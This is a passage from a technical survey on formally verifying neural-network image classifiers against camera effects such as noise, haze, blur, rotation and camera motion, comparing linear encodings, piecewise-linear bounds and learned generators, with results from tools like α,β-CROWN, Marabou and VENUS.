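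The distributions show why comparing networks at a single ε can mislead. On the training images, at ε = 0.012 (about three brightness levels), one network was robust on 100% of the images it classified correctly and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, about ten levels, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. The better network for a camera depends on how noisy the camera is. By the earlier calculation for MNIST, a box with ε = 0.04 contains independent Gaussian noise 99% of the time only if the noise has a standard deviation of at most 2.3 levels.

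For 11 of the 12 networks, the thresholds were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the threshold follows a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could allow predictions for new images without verifying them all. That seems optimistic for safety purposes, because a test on about 100 images reveals little about the rare images with very low thresholds, and most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks did not fit a log-normal distribution. A more reliable finding is that thresholds did not differ significantly between training and test images.

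An image that is fragile for one network is often, but not reliably, fragile for another. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between thresholds on the same test images averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Bosman, Münz and colleagues also found that on MNIST the threshold distributions differ significantly between classes in most cases, so a network with a good average can still be easily disturbed by noise on a particular digit.

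On harder problems, the brackets become too wide to be very informative. The next table shows test-image results for four networks, each trained both ordinarily and adversarially. A search counts as interrupted if at least one query between the largest proven size and the smallest counterexample ran out of time or memory. α,β-CROWN handled the queries for the colour-photograph and traffic-sign networks and the convolutional digit network, with a limit of one hour per query.

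| Network | Training | Interrupted searches | No query solved | Mean bracket width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| | adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | ordinary | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| | adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| | adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
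| | adversarial | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

A width of 0.048 is about 12 brightness levels, which is more than the 8/255 box that most certified training targets. For the adversarially trained traffic-sign network, the measurement therefore can't distinguish an image whose prediction flips at two levels from one whose prediction holds at ten. The graphics cards used were several years old, and newer hardware and verifiers should narrow the brackets. But adversarial training made verification harder in most of these comparisons, so the thresholds are often least certain for the networks most worth measuring.

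### Mapping the safe region

Even an exact threshold is a single number, and it depends on the shape of the noise sets. The two-pixel network has a threshold of 0.5 for boxes, yet it tolerates changes of 0.9 in the second pixel alone. A description of all the images with a positive margin would settle both cases. Mathematicians call the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs its preimage. For this network, the preimage of the positive margins is the region where

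x1 < 0.5, x1 + x2 < 1 and x1 − x2 < 1

Any noise set that fits inside this region is safe, whether it is a box, a line or an ellipse, and checking the fit doesn't require running the network again. The region also shows that brightening the first pixel by 0.5 flips the prediction regardless of how the second pixel changes, while darkening the first pixel is harmless unless the second changes a lot.

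A large network's preimage usually has too many pieces to write down, so verifiers approximate it with linear bounds. Clip-and-Verify also uses these bounds to discard the safe parts of a case. On the box with ε = 0.6, back-substitution gives m ≥ −0.2 − x1, so the third of the box where x1 < −0.2 is safe. Cutting the box at x1 = 0 gives tighter bounds, which prove that the left half is safe and that the right half is safe up to x1 = 0.15. This raises the proven share to 62.5%. The true share is about 91%, and more cuts would bring the proven share closer to it.

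Upper bounds on the margin identify the unsafe region in the same way. Since h1 + h2 is at least 2·x1, the margin is at most 1 − 2·x1, so every image with x1 > 0.5 is misclassified. An attack would have returned only one such image. Further cuts can shrink the zone between the proven safe and proven unsafe parts.

Like pixel splitting, preimage approximation is most practical when a few parameters, such as haze thickness and gain, determine the whole image. It then maps the haze and gain settings at which the network is certain to be right. The proven share of that map counts every setting equally, even though cameras encounter light haze far more often than dense fog, so it is not a probability.

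## Gain, haze and other effects that are linear in a few parameters

Haze, gain and row noise can change every pixel of an image, but a few numbers determine all the changes. A verifier can search over these numbers instead of the pixels. When the image depends linearly on them, this requires adding only one layer to the network.

### The linear encoding

Suppose k parameters, collected in a list p, determine the distorted image through the formula

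x = x0 + A·p

where x0 is the clean image and A is a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per parameter. Each column is a pattern of changes, and the parameter sets the strength of that pattern. The formula has the same form as an ordinary layer of weighted sums, with A as the weights and x0 as the constants. Placing this layer in front of the perception network f gives a new network, f(x0 + A·p), whose inputs are the parameters. If each parameter varies in its own interval, the noise set of the new network is a box, which every verifier accepts. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, trace such added layers back to a 2018 paper by Kouvaros and Lomuscio.

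A proof for the new network covers every image that the effect can produce. A counterexample is a parameter setting, which anyone can turn into an image and check. A complete verifier therefore stays complete for the true effect. The added layer contains no activations, so it adds no cases to the search.

| Effect | Distorted image | Columns of A | Parameters for a 28 × 28 digit |
|---|---|---|---|
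| Offset, such as black-level error | every pixel shifts by p | a column of ones | 1 |
| Gain | (1 + p)·x0 | the clean image x0 | 1 |
| Row noise | every pixel in row r shifts by p_r | one per row, with ones in that row and zeros elsewhere | 28 |
| Haze of known colour C | (1 − p)·x0 + p·C | C − x0 | 1 |

Placing these columns side by side combines the effects by adding their changes. Gain, offset and row noise together need only 30 parameters. The columns for gain and haze contain the clean image, so each image needs its own added layer.

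The formula no longer applies when parameters are multiplied together. If the camera applies the gain after the offset, the image is (1 + p1)·(x0 + p2), which contains p1·p2. Treating (1 + p1)·p2 as a single new parameter restores linearity but makes the noise set slightly larger. The same substitution works for haze of unknown brightness, where a parameter q replaces p·C. But q must then lie between p times the darkest haze and p times the brightest, because independent ranges for p and q would also allow brightening without any haze. VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's original format for properties, could not express linear constraints of this kind. Ladner and colleagues report that its successor appeared in 2026 to remove this and other limits.

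Gain and offset can also push a pixel past black or white, where the camera clips it. Two ReLUs per pixel reproduce the clipping exactly:

clipped value = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

This keeps the verifier complete, though each pixel that may clip adds a neuron to split. Haze needs no clipping because it mixes two values between 0 and 1.

Correlated Gaussian noise fits the formula too. The eigenvectors of its covariance matrix are perpendicular directions in which the noise varies independently. If these are the columns of A and each parameter is cut off at t of its own standard deviations, the result is a rotated box in the space of images. For two neighbouring pixels with standard deviation σ and the SIDD correlation of 0.44, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2σ in the direction that brightens both pixels and 0.75σ in the direction that brightens one while darkening the other.

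The rotated box helps with some networks but not others. It limits the difference between the two pixels to 1.06·tσ, while the ordinary box allows 2·tσ, so it suits a network that responds to differences. But in the two-pixel network, its corner reaches 1.38·tσ along the first pixel, so the prediction is safe only for tσ below 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary box. At the same t, the ordinary box contains the noise at least as often as the rotated one, so a certificate for either box is enough. A rotated box fits the noise better, but it needs as many parameters as there are pixels, so it doesn't make the search smaller. An ellipsoid would fit the noise even more closely, but it isn't a box in any coordinates.

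### False counterexamples from enclosing boxes

Suppose an effect darkens the first pixel of the running example by t and brightens the second by t. Haze does this when the first pixel is brighter than the haze's grey and the second is darker than it by the same amount. For t from 0 to 1.2, the images are (−t, t). The first neuron receives −t + t = 0 and the second receives −2t, so both output 0 and the margin stays at 1.

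The smallest box around these images lets x1 range from −1.2 to 0 and x2 from 0 to 1.2. It contains (0, 1.2), where the margin is −0.2. A complete verifier given this box correctly returns a counterexample, but the effect cannot produce that image. Using enclosing boxes would give a flip threshold of t = 1, although the effect never flips the prediction.

With the encoding, the added layer and the network's first layer merge into one layer that computes 0·t and −2t. Even interval bounds then prove that the margin is 1. If a tool keeps the two layers separate, interval propagation first computes a range for each pixel, which recreates the enclosing box and the bound of −0.2. Linear bounds avoid this loss because they back-substitute to t.

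### From lists of images to continuous ranges

An early paper, *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), avoided a continuous search. Its tool, VeriVis, handles filters that replace each pixel by the average, median, minimum or maximum of a square around it. The side of the square is a whole number of pixels, so a 28 × 28 digit has at most 27 different averaged versions, using squares from 2 × 2 to 28 × 28. Running the network on all of them is a complete check for those blurs, but it doesn't cover any blur weaker than the 2 × 2 average.

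In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved robustness over a continuous range of haze. They gave the Marabou verifier the haze formula as linear constraints, which has the same effect as adding a layer to the network. For contrast and blur, they only tested individual images. Their contrast formula is not linear in the effect's strength ε, because it divides by 1 − ε. However, it is linear in the gain g = 1/(1 − ε), since a pixel of value x becomes g·(x − 0.5) + 0.5 before clipping, so the same encoding could have covered contrast.

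The case study used six classifiers of German speed-limit signs. In tests, the network with the highest accuracy on clean images, 98.8%, became less accurate than another once the haze thickness passed about 0.7. Formal verification covered the two smallest networks and 30 images of one class. For all 30 images, the haze threshold that Marabou proved matched the one found by testing. This means that none of these predictions changed and then changed back at a haze thickness below the threshold, which testing alone could not have ruled out.

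Box thresholds predicted haze tolerance poorly. On one sign, the first network's prediction could flip in a box with ε = 0.002 and the second's at 0.006, yet the first tolerated haze up to a thickness of 0.623 and the second only up to 0.525. On another sign, both networks had a box threshold of 0.002, but their haze thresholds were 0.451 and 0.225.

The small box thresholds also matter for the haze certificates, which don't account for rounding. A camera rounds the hazy image to whole brightness levels, which moves each pixel by up to 0.002 and takes the image off the line that the certificate covers. On both of these signs, a change of about that size can flip the first network's prediction without any haze. Rounding errors are unlikely to form the worst pattern, but a proof that includes them has to allow independent noise in every pixel.

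*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) applied Marabou to brightness, contrast and independent noise, and found the network more sensitive to noise than to the other two. If brightness means an equal shift of all pixels, part of this result follows from the definitions. Independent noise of up to ε per pixel includes every equal shift of up to ε, so any network that is robust to the noise is also robust to the shift.

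The encoding is also useful for signals, as *veriFIRE* shows with a wildfire detector. The detector's network compares two infrared frames, and the added layer inserts a fire pattern of adjustable strength s into the second. The developers wanted to prove that strengthening the fire never lowers the detector's score below its value at s = 1. With a single input to search, the verifiers solved every query in under five minutes. This property still allows the score to drop as the fire strengthens; for example, it could rise from 1 to 5 and then fall to 3. Ruling that out requires comparing two strengths, and therefore two copies of the network, in one query.

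### Blur and sharpening as blends

Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, but for a fixed image it can still be linear in a parameter. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, and the grid of weights is the kernel. The identity kernel has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, so it leaves the image unchanged. Brückner and Lomuscio blend it with a target kernel K:

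(1 − z)·identity + z·K, with z from 0 to 1

The resulting image is (1 − z)·x0 + z·(K∗x0), where K∗x0 is the fully blurred image. This is the haze formula with the blurred image in place of a uniform grey, and the only column of A is K∗x0 − x0. For example, a 3 × 3 motion blur at 45° has weights of 1/3 in the centre and at two opposite corners. At z = 1/2, the blend has weights of 2/3 in the centre and 1/6 at each of those corners. For sharpening, the target kernel has 2 in the centre and −1/4 at the four nearest neighbours. Sharpening can push pixel values outside the range from black to white, so an exact model also needs clipping.

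Brückner and Lomuscio compared their method with an enclosing box that Mziou-Sallami and Adjed proposed in 2022, in which each pixel ranges from the smallest to the largest value in its neighbourhood. The box can include images that no single blur produces, because different pixels may need different kernels to reach their extremes. Even with 3 × 3 kernels, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed could certify only between 0% and 30% of the images on small classifiers. Brückner and Lomuscio could certify nothing with the box on the networks they used. With blends, they certified most properties for small kernels and weak blur, and some for larger kernels and stronger blur. However, a certificate for a blend covers only a single line of images, while a certificate for the box would cover a huge family of kernels.

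That line leaves out much of what real blur does. As a physical blur grows, its kernel usually gets wider, whereas a blend keeps the full width of the target kernel and changes only its weight relative to the sharp image. For example, if a single bright pixel moves sideways during the exposure, a three-pixel motion blur puts 1/3 of its light on each of three pixels. A blend with a five-pixel target brings the centre down to 1/3 only at z = 5/6, where it puts 1/6 on each of the other four pixels, so no value of z gives the three-pixel blur.

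Two blends, one for each range of lengths, solve this problem. If a pixel that the motion only partly covers gets a proportional weight, a straight horizontal blur one to three pixels long is exactly a blend of the identity and the three-pixel kernel, and a blur three to five pixels long is exactly a blend of the three-pixel and five-pixel kernels. For example, a four-pixel blur has the weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which is 3/8 of the three-pixel kernel plus 5/8 of the five-pixel one. Two queries with one parameter each cover every length from one to five pixels. Changes of direction are harder, since an equal mix of horizontal and vertical motion blur gives a cross rather than a diagonal line. The weights of a Gaussian blur are nonlinear in its width, so they need a different encoding.

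### How much the encoding gains in tests

In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and Nguyen compare blends with enclosing boxes on 5,508 problems. Of these, 1,620 concern image classifiers under motion blur at 0°, 45° or 90°, and the rest concern speech and heart signals. Their tool, VeriS, builds the added layer and passes the combined network to an existing verifier. The table shows the image results with the NeuralSAT verifier and a limit of 30 seconds per problem.

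| Range of z | Proofs | Counterexamples | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 0 to 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

With enclosing boxes, the verifier returned a counterexample for all 1,620 problems. VeriS proved 1,099 of the same properties for the blur itself, so at least 1,099 of the counterexamples were images that the blur cannot produce. The comparison makes boxes look somewhat worse than they are, because Duong, Le and Nguyen computed each pixel's range from limits on the kernel weights, and they acknowledge that tighter ranges may be possible. For a single blend, the smallest box lets each pixel vary only between its clean value and its fully blurred value.

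Having only one parameter also changes which search works best. α,β-CROWN solved 77% to 81% of the motion-blur problems, depending on the angle, when it split the interval of z, compared with 65% to 70% when it split neurons.

### Adding independent noise to every pixel

A blurred or hazy picture also contains readout noise and rounding errors, which differ from pixel to pixel. Adding them to the encoding is simple:

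x = x0 + A·p + r, with each r_i between −ε_i and ε_i

The added layer now has k + d inputs for an image with d values. Its weight matrix is [A I], where the identity matrix I passes each r_i to its own pixel. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues use this layer to combine blur with pixel noise in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*.

Adding noise to each pixel thickens the original line or surface of images, but the resulting set can still be much smaller than a box that encloses it. In the running example, adding noise of up to 0.1 per pixel to the effect (−t, t) lowers the smallest margin from 1 to 0.8. The smallest box around these images contains (0.1, 1.3), where the margin is −0.4.

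Adding pixel noise raises the number of parameters for a hazy MNIST digit from one to 785. Halving the intervals of so many inputs is impractical, so a complete verifier has to split neurons instead, and the noise makes more of them unstable. The combined problem also includes the ordinary box around the clean image, at p = 0, so it is at least as hard to certify as that box. A verifier can still split the interval of p and use linear bounds for the pixel noise. The result is sound, but the verifier is not guaranteed to reach a final answer unless it also splits neurons.

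The order of the effects also matters. Optical blur happens before the sensor adds noise, as in the formula above. Software sharpening happens afterwards and amplifies the noise. The image is then a convolution of x0 + r, which contains products of the blend parameter and the noise. Duong and colleagues write that both orders lead to a network of the same form, but when the noise comes first, the layer's weights depend on r, so the layer isn't linear. One sound alternative is to model the noise as added after sharpening, with a larger bound. The absolute weights of the sharpening kernel above add up to 3, so independent noise of up to 3ε after sharpening covers noise of up to ε before it. This larger noise set ignores the correlations that sharpening creates, so it can reintroduce false counterexamples.

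Duong and colleagues also replaced the blend with a kernel in which each weight has its own parameter, to cover slightly uneven kernels and directions between the chosen angles. The next table shows their results with α,β-CROWN on 300 problems with horizontal motion blur and pixel noise of up to 0.04, or about ten brightness levels.

| Noise set | Proofs | Counterexamples | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
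| Blend | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Separate kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Separate weights, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Separate weights, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The number of undecided problems hardly changed, because the verifier could find counterexamples for many of the harder ones. In another test, with arbitrary kernels, the number undecided rose from 87 to 168 out of 300 as the share of adjustable weights grew from 20% to 100%.

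Duong and colleagues conclude that networks that seemed highly robust under earlier methods are vulnerable to combined distortions. The earlier certificates are still correct for the smaller sets they cover. In the table above, replacing the blend with separate kernel weights added 47 counterexamples, and noise on all pixels added another 86. The kernel weights mattered more in a separate test on CIFAR-100, where noise of up to 0.01 alone produced counterexamples for 0% of the problems. Letting each kernel weight vary by 0.1 raised this to 85%, and increasing the noise to 0.04 raised it only to 88%.

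Some of these distortions may not be blur. The weights of a real blur add up to 1, which preserves brightness, but here they vary independently. In one of the paper's examples, a 5 × 5 kernel for directions from 0° to 45°, eleven weights each range from 0 to 1/5, so their sum can vary by 2.2. The counterexamples look much like the original images, with a structural similarity of around 0.8 (identical images score 1). That makes extreme brightening unlikely, but a moving camera still might not be able to produce them. Setting the centre weight to 1 minus the sum of the others would preserve brightness and keep the layer linear. A further linear constraint could stop the centre weight from becoming negative.

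## Blur, camera motion and other nonlinear effects

Rotation, camera motion and blur of varying width are controlled by only a few parameters, but pixel values do not depend linearly on them, so a single added layer cannot reproduce these effects. A verifier can instead bound each pixel's values between straight lines, or search the images generated by a second neural network that imitates the effect. The bounds also admit images that the effect cannot produce, and the second network may miss some of the images that the effect can produce.

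### Why the images lie on a curve

Suppose Gaussian blur spreads a dot of brightness 1 along a row of five pixels. If the blur has a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, each neighbour of the centre pixel receives 0.11. At 1 pixel it receives 0.24, but at 1.5 pixels it receives 0.23, because more of the light reaches the outer pixels. In the average of the first and last images, each neighbour has 0.17 and each outer pixel has 0.06. No blur between 0.5 and 1.5 pixels produces this average, because when a neighbour has 0.17, an outer pixel has only 0.003.

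Rotation and camera motion bend the path in another way. To compute the new image, software finds, for each pixel, the point of the original image that now appears there. This point usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four around it (bilinear interpolation). As the camera turns, the point moves across the original image, and the pixel's brightness follows the brightness at that point. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) shows a pixel in a picture of a traffic sign that goes from black to white to grey while the camera turns by 10°.

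For a camera that turns sideways, the path has a short formula. Let u be a pixel's horizontal distance from the image centre and f the focal length, both in pixels. The pixel looks in a direction arctan(u/f) away from the camera's axis. After a turn by the angle ψ, it shows what was previously at

u0 = f · tan(ψ + arctan(u/f))

With a focal length of f = 100 pixels, a camera turn of 1° moves the centre pixel by 1.7 pixels and a pixel 50 to the side by 2.2 pixels, so the turn stretches the image as well as shifting it.

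### Lines above and below each pixel

In the two-pixel network, suppose the camera shifts sideways by s pixels, with s from 0 to 2. A faint bright line crosses the first pixel, and the second lies in an area that gets steadily brighter:

x1 = 0.4 · (1 − |s − 1|)

x2 = 0.4 · s

The first pixel brightens by 0.4 and then returns to its clean value. The smallest margin on this path is 0.2, so the prediction doesn't change. Checking the smallest box around the path can't prove this, because the box also contains (0.4, 0.8), where the margin is −0.2.

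DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, replaced the fixed interval for each pixel with two linear functions of the parameters, one below the pixel's value and one above it. In the example, x2 is already linear, but one upper line for x1 is not enough to keep the margin positive. The line would have to be below 0.5 at s = 0 and below 0.2 at s = 2, where x2 is 0.8. It would then be below 0.35 at s = 1, where x1 is 0.4, so it would not be an upper bound.

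Two upper lines, x1 ≤ 0.4·s and x1 ≤ 0.8 − 0.4·s, solve the problem because together they follow the peak exactly. The smallest margin between the bounds is then 0.2, the true value. Batten, Zheng and colleagues compute such piecewise linear bounds for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024). The verifier receives the bounds as constraints that tie every pixel to the same parameter.

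To find a lower bound for one pixel, the method computes the pixel's true value at sampled parameter settings. A small linear program then finds the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap. For a bound with two segments, the method divides the range where a single line fits badly and fits one line to each part. Both lines must stay below the samples over the whole range, so the higher of the two is also a lower bound at every sample.

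Between the samples, a line may still rise above the true curve. Let v be the amount by which it does so. If v changes by at most L per unit of the parameter, then on an interval of width w

largest v ≤ v(midpoint) + L·w/2

The method halves the intervals until this limit is within a set tolerance of the largest violation it has found. It then lowers the line by that violation plus the tolerance, which makes the bound valid for every parameter value. The constant L depends on how fast the source point moves and how steeply the brightness changes in the grid squares it crosses. With L = 0.5 per degree and a tolerance of 0.01, intervals of 0.04° are always narrow enough, and wider ones suffice where the line is well below the curve.

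Batten and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01, which is about 2.5 brightness levels. Each bound can be loose by that amount, independently at each pixel. The tolerance is slightly larger than 2/255, the half-width of the box on which certified training often works, so it alone may prevent a proof on a fragile network.

The shape of the bounds also limits how tight they can be. An upper bound made from the lowest of several lines can follow a single peak but not a dip between two peaks. Similarly, a lower bound made from the highest of several lines cannot follow a peak between two dips. Adding segments brings the enclosure closer to the smallest convex region around the curve, but cannot make it tighter than that region.

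The next table compares one and two segments on a small convolutional network. It shows the share of 50 MNIST images that the verifier VENUS proved safe within 30 minutes each.

| Distortion | Linear bounds | Piecewise linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (10°) | 20% | 48% |
| Shear (0.2) | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling (1.3) | 0% | 10% |
| Translation (0.15) | 0% | 32% |

The tighter bounds also reduced the average running time in all four cases. On a two-layer network, the tighter bounds added at most six percentage points, mainly because Batten and colleagues tested that network on distortions so small that the pixel curves were almost straight.

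Some of the improvement over DeepG comes from the verifier rather than the bounds. For small colour photographs with a combined rotation and shear, DeepG certified 54.2% of the images. Linear bounds with VENUS certified 65.0%, and piecewise bounds certified 66.0%.

### Checking counterexamples against the true effect

VENUS is a complete verifier, but here it is complete only for the enclosure. A counterexample pairs a parameter value with pixel values that lie between the bounds, but the effect may not produce those pixel values at that parameter value. For example, with the single upper line x1 ≤ 0.4, a verifier could return s = 2 and the image (0.4, 0.8). This is a false alarm, because the true image at s = 2 is (0, 0.8), where the margin is 0.2.

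The check takes little compute, because it only requires generating the true image at the reported parameter value and running the network on it. If the prediction flips, the counterexample is real and the search ends. If it doesn't, the property is still undecided, since the prediction may flip at another parameter value.

Batten and colleagues' results on the two-layer network include such false alarms. Under shear, VENUS proved 20% of the 50 images safe with linear bounds and reported counterexamples for the rest. With piecewise bounds, it proved 26% safe and again reported counterexamples for the rest. The looser linear bounds therefore produced counterexamples for at least 3 images whose prediction no shear in the range changes. Some of the remaining counterexamples may also be false, because the piecewise bounds can also include images that no shear in the range produces.

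After a false alarm, a verifier can split the parameter range and enclose each part separately. In the two-pixel example, splitting at s = 1 makes both pixels linear on each half, and two runs with single lines prove the property. In general, let M be the largest second derivative of a smooth pixel curve. On a part of width w, the straight line between the curve's ends is off by at most

M·w²/8

Halving the range therefore divides this error by four. Pixel curves have kinks where the source point crosses from one grid square to the next, and near a kink the error only halves. The tolerance doesn't shrink with the range, so it has to be reduced separately.

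If it is, and the verifier is complete on each part, repeated splitting eventually settles every case except possibly those where the smallest true margin is exactly zero. The enclosures eventually become tight enough for a proof if the true margin is positive everywhere, and the checks eventually find a real counterexample if it is negative somewhere.

To certify rotations of 30° on MNIST, Batten and colleagues split the range into ten parts of 3° each. Piecewise bounds certified 92.9% of the images, compared with 87.8% for DeepG. But each part needs new bounds for every pixel and another run of the verifier, and the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A camera can shift along three axes and rotate about three, so ten parts per parameter would require a million runs for one image. Batten and colleagues therefore prefer to tighten the bounds over the whole range.

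### A camera that moves in front of a flat scene

When a camera moves, nearer parts of the scene shift further in the image than distant ones, so an exact calculation normally needs a three-dimensional model. Durand and colleagues avoid needing one by assuming that the scene is flat, like a traffic sign or a runway, and that nothing moves in front of it. The camera's position and orientation then determine where each point of the scene appears through a homography, a mapping that divides by the distance along the line of sight. If the camera only rotates, this mapping is exact for any scene.

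They derived the pixel paths from the homography and extended the method of Batten and colleagues to those paths. For image rotations of up to 5°, their faster version computed the bounds in 7 seconds per MNIST digit instead of 88, and in 99 seconds per colour photograph instead of 910. The enclosures were up to 7% smaller.

The share of 100 MNIST images that VENUS certified fell quickly as the range of sideways turn (yaw) grew, from 76% at 1° to 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and none at 10°. Each test used one enclosure for the whole range. A larger range includes more views of each digit, some of which may really change the prediction, and it also makes the bounds looser. Splitting the range would remove only this looseness. The angles are somewhat arbitrary because MNIST has no camera data, so Durand and colleagues had to choose a focal length.

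Up-and-down turns (pitch) of up to 5° were harder still on MNIST, where VENUS certified only 5% of the images. For colour photographs, pitch was slightly easier than yaw, with 10% certified compared with 7%. On the traffic-sign networks, VENUS certified no image for any of the six motions, though 178 runs ended in a timeout. Durand and colleagues conclude that these networks are highly vulnerable to camera motion. They may be right, but a missing certificate doesn't show it, because a loose enclosure or a timeout can also prevent certification.

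When a real camera turns, it captures part of the scene that the original image does not contain, so the software has to fill a gap at the edge of the picture. For sideways turns of up to 2.5° on colour photographs, VENUS certified 34% of the images when the gap was black and 42% when it repeated or mirrored the nearest image content. None of these fillings matches what the camera would have recorded, so the certificates are exact only for the part of the picture that was already visible.

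Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is in sight. They certified 16% of the test images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft approaching at 60 m/s covers 10 cm in less than 2 milliseconds. A movement that small hardly changes the picture of a distant runway, so the 16% may be due as much to loose bounds as to the classifier, which had no robustness training.

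### MetaRoom: camera motion as a box

The verification competition has its own camera-motion problems, called MetaRoom. Hu, Liu and colleagues, who have also used randomized smoothing to certify networks against camera motion, built them from dense 3D scans of indoor objects. As Ladner and colleagues describe, each problem starts with a single parameter, a shift along one axis or a rotation about another. The proposers project the scan into the picture over the whole range of motion and record each pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier receives only these ranges, which form a box over the 5,376 values of a 32 × 56 colour picture.

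A box that bounds each pixel independently does not record which pixel values occur together. A scan consists of separate points, and each pixel takes its colour from the nearest point that falls into it, so the colour changes in jumps as the camera moves. If n pixels each jump once, the camera produces at most n + 1 different images, and running the network on all of them would be a complete check. The box around the same images has at least 2^n corners, and a proof over the box must also cover everything between them.

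This may explain why the movements are so small. The stated examples are 0.00001 m (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025°. If the picture spans 60°, that rotation shifts it by about 1/4,300 of a pixel. A robot turning at only 1° per second rotates 40 times as far during a 0.01-second exposure. We can therefore infer little about camera motion in practice from the near-complete success of α,β-CROWN on these problems.

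A proof for the box still covers the motion if the recorded ranges include every camera position, not just sampled ones. Counterexamples are less useful. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists several for MetaRoom, but each gives pixel values without a camera position, so it can't be checked by regenerating the image at a reported parameter value. The competition's new file format allows linear constraints, which would make it possible to keep the camera parameter in the problem.

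### Learned generators

Snow or dirt on a lens has no simple formula from which to compute bounds. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learn the distortion from examples. They train a generator, a neural network that takes a clean image and a short list of numbers z and returns a distorted image. Placing the generator in front of the classifier gives one network with z as its input. This is the encoding from the previous section, with a whole network in place of the linear layer. The noise set contains every image that the generator G produces for

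‖z‖ ≤ δ

Most image generators end in a layer of sigmoids (784 of them for MNIST), which keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. Sigmoids are curved, so a verifier that approximates them with straight lines can return false counterexamples. Wu and colleagues start with rough linear bounds and check each counterexample. If a sigmoid's output in the counterexample does not match its input, they add a two-segment bound that passes through the correct value and excludes the false one. They repeat this until the verifier finds a proof or a counterexample that is consistent with every sigmoid.

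The refinement helped moderately. For sheared digits on one pair of networks, the largest certified δ averaged 0.104 with linear bounds alone and 0.139 when the verifier also split ReLUs. It reached 0.157 with the added segments, while the average running time rose from 8 to 84 seconds. For fog on colour photographs, adding the segments raised the average δ from 0.273 to 0.287.

A proof covers only the images that the generator produces. If the generator was not trained on wet snow, the proof doesn't apply to wet snow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They cite a theoretical result that a well-trained generator comes within a small distance β of most real distorted images. The prediction may still change within that distance, so a proof would have to cover everything within β of the generated images, and even then it would hold only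 with high probability.

A counterexample is a generated image that changes the classifier's prediction, but it may not look like anything a camera would record. Someone has to inspect the image to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If the generator is at fault, the counterexample still shows where it needs more training data.

The size δ has no physical unit. The generator scales z differently for each image, so δ = 0.1 may mean a slight blur on one digit and a stronger one on another. For an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, the number of certified images fell from 86 at δ = 0.1 to 65 at δ = 0.5 for Gaussian blur, and from 51 to 1 for rotation. The blur and rotation scales are unrelated, so these results don't prove that the classifier tolerates blur better than rotation.

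The distortions in these tests came from image-processing code, not from photographs taken in bad weather. Rotation, shear and Gaussian blur have exact formulas, so line bounds could have covered the true effect. The competition's problem set for "real-world distribution shifts" uses only shear. There is the least evidence for learned generators on effects that have no formula, where they are most useful.

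A generator can also replace the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* did this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The generator creates an image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent all changes in the surroundings. The controller computes a steering command from that image. The combined network has only four inputs, so a verifier can split their ranges. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems that require this network's command to stay close to that of a simpler linear model.

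With the generator in front of the network, a property can refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixel values. However, two numbers then have to represent every shadow, skid mark and change of light on the taxiway. A proof does not cover a shadow that no combination of these two numbers can produce.

Another set of competition problems pairs a generator with a network that estimates distance. The generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second network must estimate that distance to within a small error. Since developers train the two networks together, agreement between them is weak evidence that either one would be accurate for a real vehicle.

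### A wildfire detector whose blur varies

*veriFIRE* uses a learned encoding for an effect that does have a known function. An early fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, so the sensor's optics determine how its light spreads. The spread differs slightly even between sensors of the same model, and the detector should recognise a fire with any of them.

The manufacturer supplies a function ψ(x, y, σ) and has confirmed it with laboratory measurements. The inputs x and y give the fire's position within the central pixel, each from −0.5 to 0.5, and σ controls the width of the blur. The function returns 25 numbers that describe how the light is distributed over a 5 × 5 pixel patch. Multiplying them by the intensity I gives the fire pattern.

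The function is a nonlinear simulation that current verifiers cannot process directly, so the developers trained a surrogate network B on parameter settings and the patterns the function returns for them. B has four inputs, three hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 neurons, 25 outputs and 18,521 parameters.

A fixed insertion layer E then places the pattern in the picture. Its constants are the recorded background, and its weights add the 25 outputs to the centre of the second infrared frame. The result goes to the detector f, a convolutional network with 92,481 parameters that examines two frames of 25 × 25 pixels. The property is

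f(E(B(x, y, σ, I))) ≥ τ for all x, y, σ and I in their ranges

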